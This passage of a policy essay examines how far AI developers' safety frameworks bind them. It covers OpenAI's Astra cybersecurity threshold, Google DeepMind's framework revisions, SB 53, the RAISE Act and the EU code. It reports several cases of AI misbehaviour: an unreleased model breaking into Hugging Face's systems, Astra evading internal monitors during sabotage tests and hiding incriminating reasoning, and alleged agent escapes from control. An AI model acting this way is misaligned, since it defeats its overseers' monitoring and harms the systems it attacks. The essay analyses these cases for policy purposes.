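In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Then, on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

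The duty to halt development applies once a model has reached the threshold. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach it, the framework already requires additional safeguards during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow its work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

OpenAI paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and it monitored every use of Astra as an agent. On August 18, a significant number of these activities were still on hold, as was the largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI later attributed its two-week pause in training to the Hugging Face break-in, so the threshold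 accounts for only part of the slowdown.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported from the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been monitored at all because the company had underestimated what it could do. A framework that relies on a company's forecasts is weak when the company underestimates a model.

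OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model was Critical, the company's first at that level, and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

It is hard to call this a breach, because OpenAI had new safeguards in place by the time it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. It also acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof. But because OpenAI is its own judge, it could announce the problem and the solution together.

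It is difficult for outsiders to judge whether the safeguards were enough. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, at first to a small group of testers.

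However, OpenAI admitted in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Astra was also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. OpenAI considers monitoring a second layer of protection behind the model's own alignment, and the jailbreak tests leave out other defences. Even so, the framework sets no numerical threshold for failure, on refusals or anything else. Stein-Perlman's 2025 objection applies here to the most dangerous model OpenAI had yet released.

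The episode is awkward for the critics too, because OpenAI kept to a rule that had become a disadvantage in a close race. It could have raised the threshold or invoked the clause on rivals. Instead it declared that the model had crossed the threshold and, in *Path to Astra*, defended the release by citing its own safeguards.

The promised update has been slow. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate compliance framework, it still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it promised to "evolve" the document to cover training as well as release. In late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that companies should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices. OpenAI's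 *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, covers safeguards from research to release, but it explains what the company does rather than updating the framework.

This leaves some of OpenAI's most demanding practices outside its framework. OpenAI could probably relax its monitoring of training runs, for example, without amending the framework. An amendment that added these practices would protect the public better than leaving the text unchanged.

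### Google DeepMind's added thresholds

Google DeepMind has amended its framework more often than OpenAI has, mostly by adding to it. It described version 1.0, from May 2024, as exploratory and planned to put it fully into practice by early 2025. Version 2.0, from February 2025, added a recommended level of security for each of the framework's thresholds, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels. It also added a procedure for approving releases and an approach to models that might deceive their developers.

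In version 3.0, released in September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework. The two risks are not identical, but the contrast counts against the idea that competitive pressure leads companies to loosen their frameworks with every amendment. It also weakens OpenAI's case that this kind of risk does not belong in a safety framework.

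On April 17, 2026, Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its framework, which added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to give earlier warning. The company had already written that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

The additions are often weaker than they first appear. The security levels in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework are recommendations, and the company argued that strict security at one developer achieves much less if others do not follow. This is a reasonable point about theft, since a thief can target the least protected developer. But a company that falls short of its own recommendation has not clearly broken a promise. Adding thresholds makes a framework more informative, but makes it more binding only if the company must take a specific action when a model reaches one.

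The Midas Project's complaint about the Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade concerned compliance, since Google did not change its framework to allow the upgrade. Google eventually mentioned additional tests. If it ran them in time, it followed the rule but explained itself badly; otherwise, it breached the rule. A ban on amendments would have made no difference in either case, but publishing the tests and their dates might have shown whether Google complied.

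*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study that grades the companies' documents, argues that outsiders cannot tell whether an amendment adapts a framework or weakens it without a change log and the reasons for the change. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that in version 3.0 it had "sharpened" its definitions of the critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. A sharper definition may be easier to test, but it may also let through models that the old one would have caught, and readers can find out only by comparing the two texts. Google DeepMind announced version 3.1 by adding a section to the same web page, which anyone who had read it in September had little reason to revisit.

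A change log is useful only if it lists every change. OpenAI published a log and its reasons in 2025, but the log left out the removal of tests on fine-tuned models. A former employee pointed out the removal.

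## Whether law can make a framework binding

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets the state seek a penalty from an AI company that breaks its own safety framework, though the company may still rewrite the framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Before then, an outsider who caught an American AI company breaking its framework could do little except complain in public.

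### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the risks of using models internally. A company must explain how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, but it can choose a lax rule because the Legislature did not set any thresholds or safeguards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" focused on transparency.

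Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A company violates the law if it fails to follow its framework, or if it makes a materially misleading statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. This protection could matter a great deal, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company ran a test on time or at all.

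These duties answer the critics' objection about breach. A company still judges its own compliance first, but the Attorney General can now disagree and ask a court to decide.

The law restricts amendments much less. A company that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval, and the Legislature set no standard for the justification. A company can therefore delete an inconvenient rule, as long as it does so before breaking that rule.

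The deadline leaves a further gap because it runs from the date of the change, so a company can act on an amendment before publishing it. A company could drop a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that the rule would have blocked, and publish the amendment almost a month later. However, by the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. If that report misled readers about which rules applied, the Attorney General could sue over it.

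When Anthropic explained in December 2025 how it would comply with SB 53, it wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped its pause commitment and published its reasons at length. SB 53 would have allowed this even if it had covered that commitment.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's law. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, but they may amend it if they publish the changes. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act therefore adds another enforcer and a somewhat larger fine, but it places no real limit on what a company may delete from its framework.

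The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still comply with the Act by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. Under the code's safety chapter, companies may update their frameworks, but they must record how and why they did so and give the European Commission's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days.

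They must also keep the framework "state of the art". An amendment that left a framework far behind those of comparable companies might therefore violate the code, however well the company explained it. Of the rules in the three regimes, this one comes closest to limiting how far a company can weaken its framework. The limit is loose, because the state of the art might itself decline if all the leading companies weakened their frameworks together.

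The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, which is much harder to treat as a business expense than California's $1 million.

But the public may learn less under the European system, because companies can publish a summary of the framework they give the regulator. The AI Office can compare the full versions, while outsiders have to rely on what the company chooses to summarize.

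### The two-document arrangement

Anthropic and OpenAI use documents separate from their voluntary frameworks to satisfy these laws. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes it as the first such plan from a major AI company. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers both SB 53 and the EU code.

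The companies give similar reasons. Anthropic wrote that the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and reflect what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that exceed legal requirements. This reasoning has some merit, because if every promise in a voluntary framework exposed a company to fines, its lawyers would have good reason to remove the most ambitious ones.

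Gallagher of the Midas Project described Anthropic's compliance framework as "significantly thinner" than the RSP, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. She argued that this leaves the detailed promises voluntary and the legally binding ones vague. She accused Anthropic of treating the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments".

Much can depend on which of OpenAI's two documents the law covers. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the *Preparedness Framework* and Tier 3 in the *Frontier Governance Framework* describe almost the same model, one that can break into well-defended systems without human help.

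Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development when a model reaches this level. It attaches no such rule to Tier 3. Instead, a general passage covering every tier says that OpenAI will apply "appropriate" safeguards and will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". A model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. One can infer that work must otherwise stop, but OpenAI does not commit to this, and it decides which risks are acceptable.

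When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, it was following a rule in its Preparedness Framework, which is a voluntary document. If it had ignored the rule, the Attorney General would have found it easier to prove a breach of that framework than of the text OpenAI had designated under SB 53.

The compliance framework is stricter in other respects. It covers harmful manipulation, which the EU code requires companies to assess, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. The law therefore made OpenAI bring back a subject similar to one it had deleted, but only modestly, since OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has no tiers for it. OpenAI must also present material changes to the compliance framework to a board committee, and publish a log of them with reasons within 30 days. At least on paper, it would be harder to leave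 a change out of this log than it was to leave the tests on fine-tuned models out of the list in 2025.

SB 53 may cover the voluntary frameworks, despite what the companies' labels suggest. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the RSP and the Preparedness Framework fairly well. A company could reply that the law requires it to follow one framework and that it has said which one. But the law also forbids misleading statements, in any document, about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary framework while ignoring it might therefore be liable for the claim.

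### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 faced its first public test less than six weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by not putting the required safeguards against misalignment in place. OpenAI had not yet published its compliance framework, and the Midas Project treated the promises in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding.

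OpenAI replied that the rule was ambiguously worded but applied only to models with long-range autonomy, and that it had clarified this in the safety report. In Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, a spokesperson added that the model had not shown such autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

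The critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought the wording was clear, as did Mowshowitz and Adler. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. And if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

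The critics have the better reading, since the framework does not make autonomy a condition. An honest misreading would not necessarily protect the company, because SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. Even so, a court could well treat a plausible misreading as less serious and impose a smaller penalty.

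OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding one sentence about autonomy to the framework and publishing a justification, which would have made the release compliant. Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it beforehand. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies, which may adopt any plan they like and change it as needed, as long as they do not violate it or lie about it.

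The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding appears to have been made either way. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a question before a model is released. OpenAI therefore released GPT-5.3-Codex based on its own interpretation.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which made the argument about autonomy much harder to repeat. In Nolan's later article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026), Johnston pointed out that the models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, had plainly worked on their own for long stretches, and asked where the safeguards were. The break-in does not prove that the weaker GPT-5.3-Codex could also work autonomously for long stretches in February. Johnston also acknowledged that the framework's phrase about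 flaws "of all severity levels" left room to argue over whether the new models were Critical. OpenAI had already copied that phrase into its compliance framework, so a court may have to interpret it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, unless they do so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Mission Local reported that the state agreed the break-in fell below the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but thought there was more work to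 do.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported.

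The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its AI agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed his investigation.

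The court has not yet tested these allegations. If Bonta wins on the claim that OpenAI misled people, companies may have to take their public safety promises more seriously, regardless of which document they designate under SB 53. But the ruling would mainly help against companies whose actions contradict what they say publicly. A company that openly withdraws a promise and then follows the new text has not misled anyone about what it is doing now.

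### Standards that companies do not write

Gallagher identifies three remaining gaps: the laws set few minimum standards for what a framework must contain, no independent party checks whether a company followed it, and nothing prevents the company from weakening it. She also considers California's fine, at most $1 million per violation, too small to deter anyone. When she wrote, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or $1 million in less than half an hour, though a serious case could involve several violations.

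Independent audits are the most common proposal, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has begun building the means to carry them out. Gallagher supports audits but thinks they would achieve little alone. An auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that the company had complied, because in her view Anthropic designed the document to be easy to satisfy.

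She compares this with accounting. American companies hire their auditors but do not write the rules the auditors apply. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit with technical expertise, writes them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator. For AI, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market of private regulators. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, then license and oversee competing private bodies that work out how to achieve them.

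Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, defends the present approach. He says the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53 is arguably better for not prescribing any. This is a strong objection to writing detailed tests into a statute, and it is supported by the fact that some of Anthropic's tests stopped being informative within a couple of years.

The need to revise standards as the science changes is a weaker objection to the accounting model. Accounting standards change too, but a company cannot change them for itself just before it publishes its results. An outside body could update AI standards as often as the science required, but it would need people who understand the most advanced models, and many of them work for the companies it would regulate.

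If private regulators competed, a company could also choose the most lenient one. Anthropic (2026) recognized a similar danger, "evaluator shopping", in policy proposals published in June, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones to companies at random. The same remedy might work for private regulators, although it would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.

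Anthropic's proposals would strengthen enforcement considerably. Developers would certify each year that they had followed their frameworks, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted risk report would publish a review of it. Penalties would grow with a company's global revenue and with repeated violations. However, Anthropic asks only that a framework "describe the developer’s process for modifying" it, which would leave companies as free to amend their frameworks as they are now.

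Anthropic lists, without fully endorsing it, an option that would let a government agency seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models, if either the company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. A company could not avoid these penalties by rewriting its framework, because the agency's power would depend on the risk found, not on the company's rules.

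Gallagher does not explain how a barrier to weakening would work. A complete ban would have blocked sensible changes, such as Anthropic's longer testing deadline, and would encourage companies to promise as little as possible, the problem Stein-Perlman saw in a "wall of shame". A waiting period would be less drastic. If companies had to publish any weakening 30 days before relying on it, instead of up to 30 days afterwards, employees and regulators could at least object before the release.

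Congress may override the state laws that make frameworks binding. In March 2026, the White House recommended that federal law replace state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, minimum standards or independent checks. Anthropic argued in June that Congress should displace state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the toughest measures in the company's own proposals. Amodei called for guardrails again in November, in the essay that announced the company's release pause. If Congress followed the March recommendations, American companies could lose the legal duty to follow their frameworks less than two years after California created it in SB 53.
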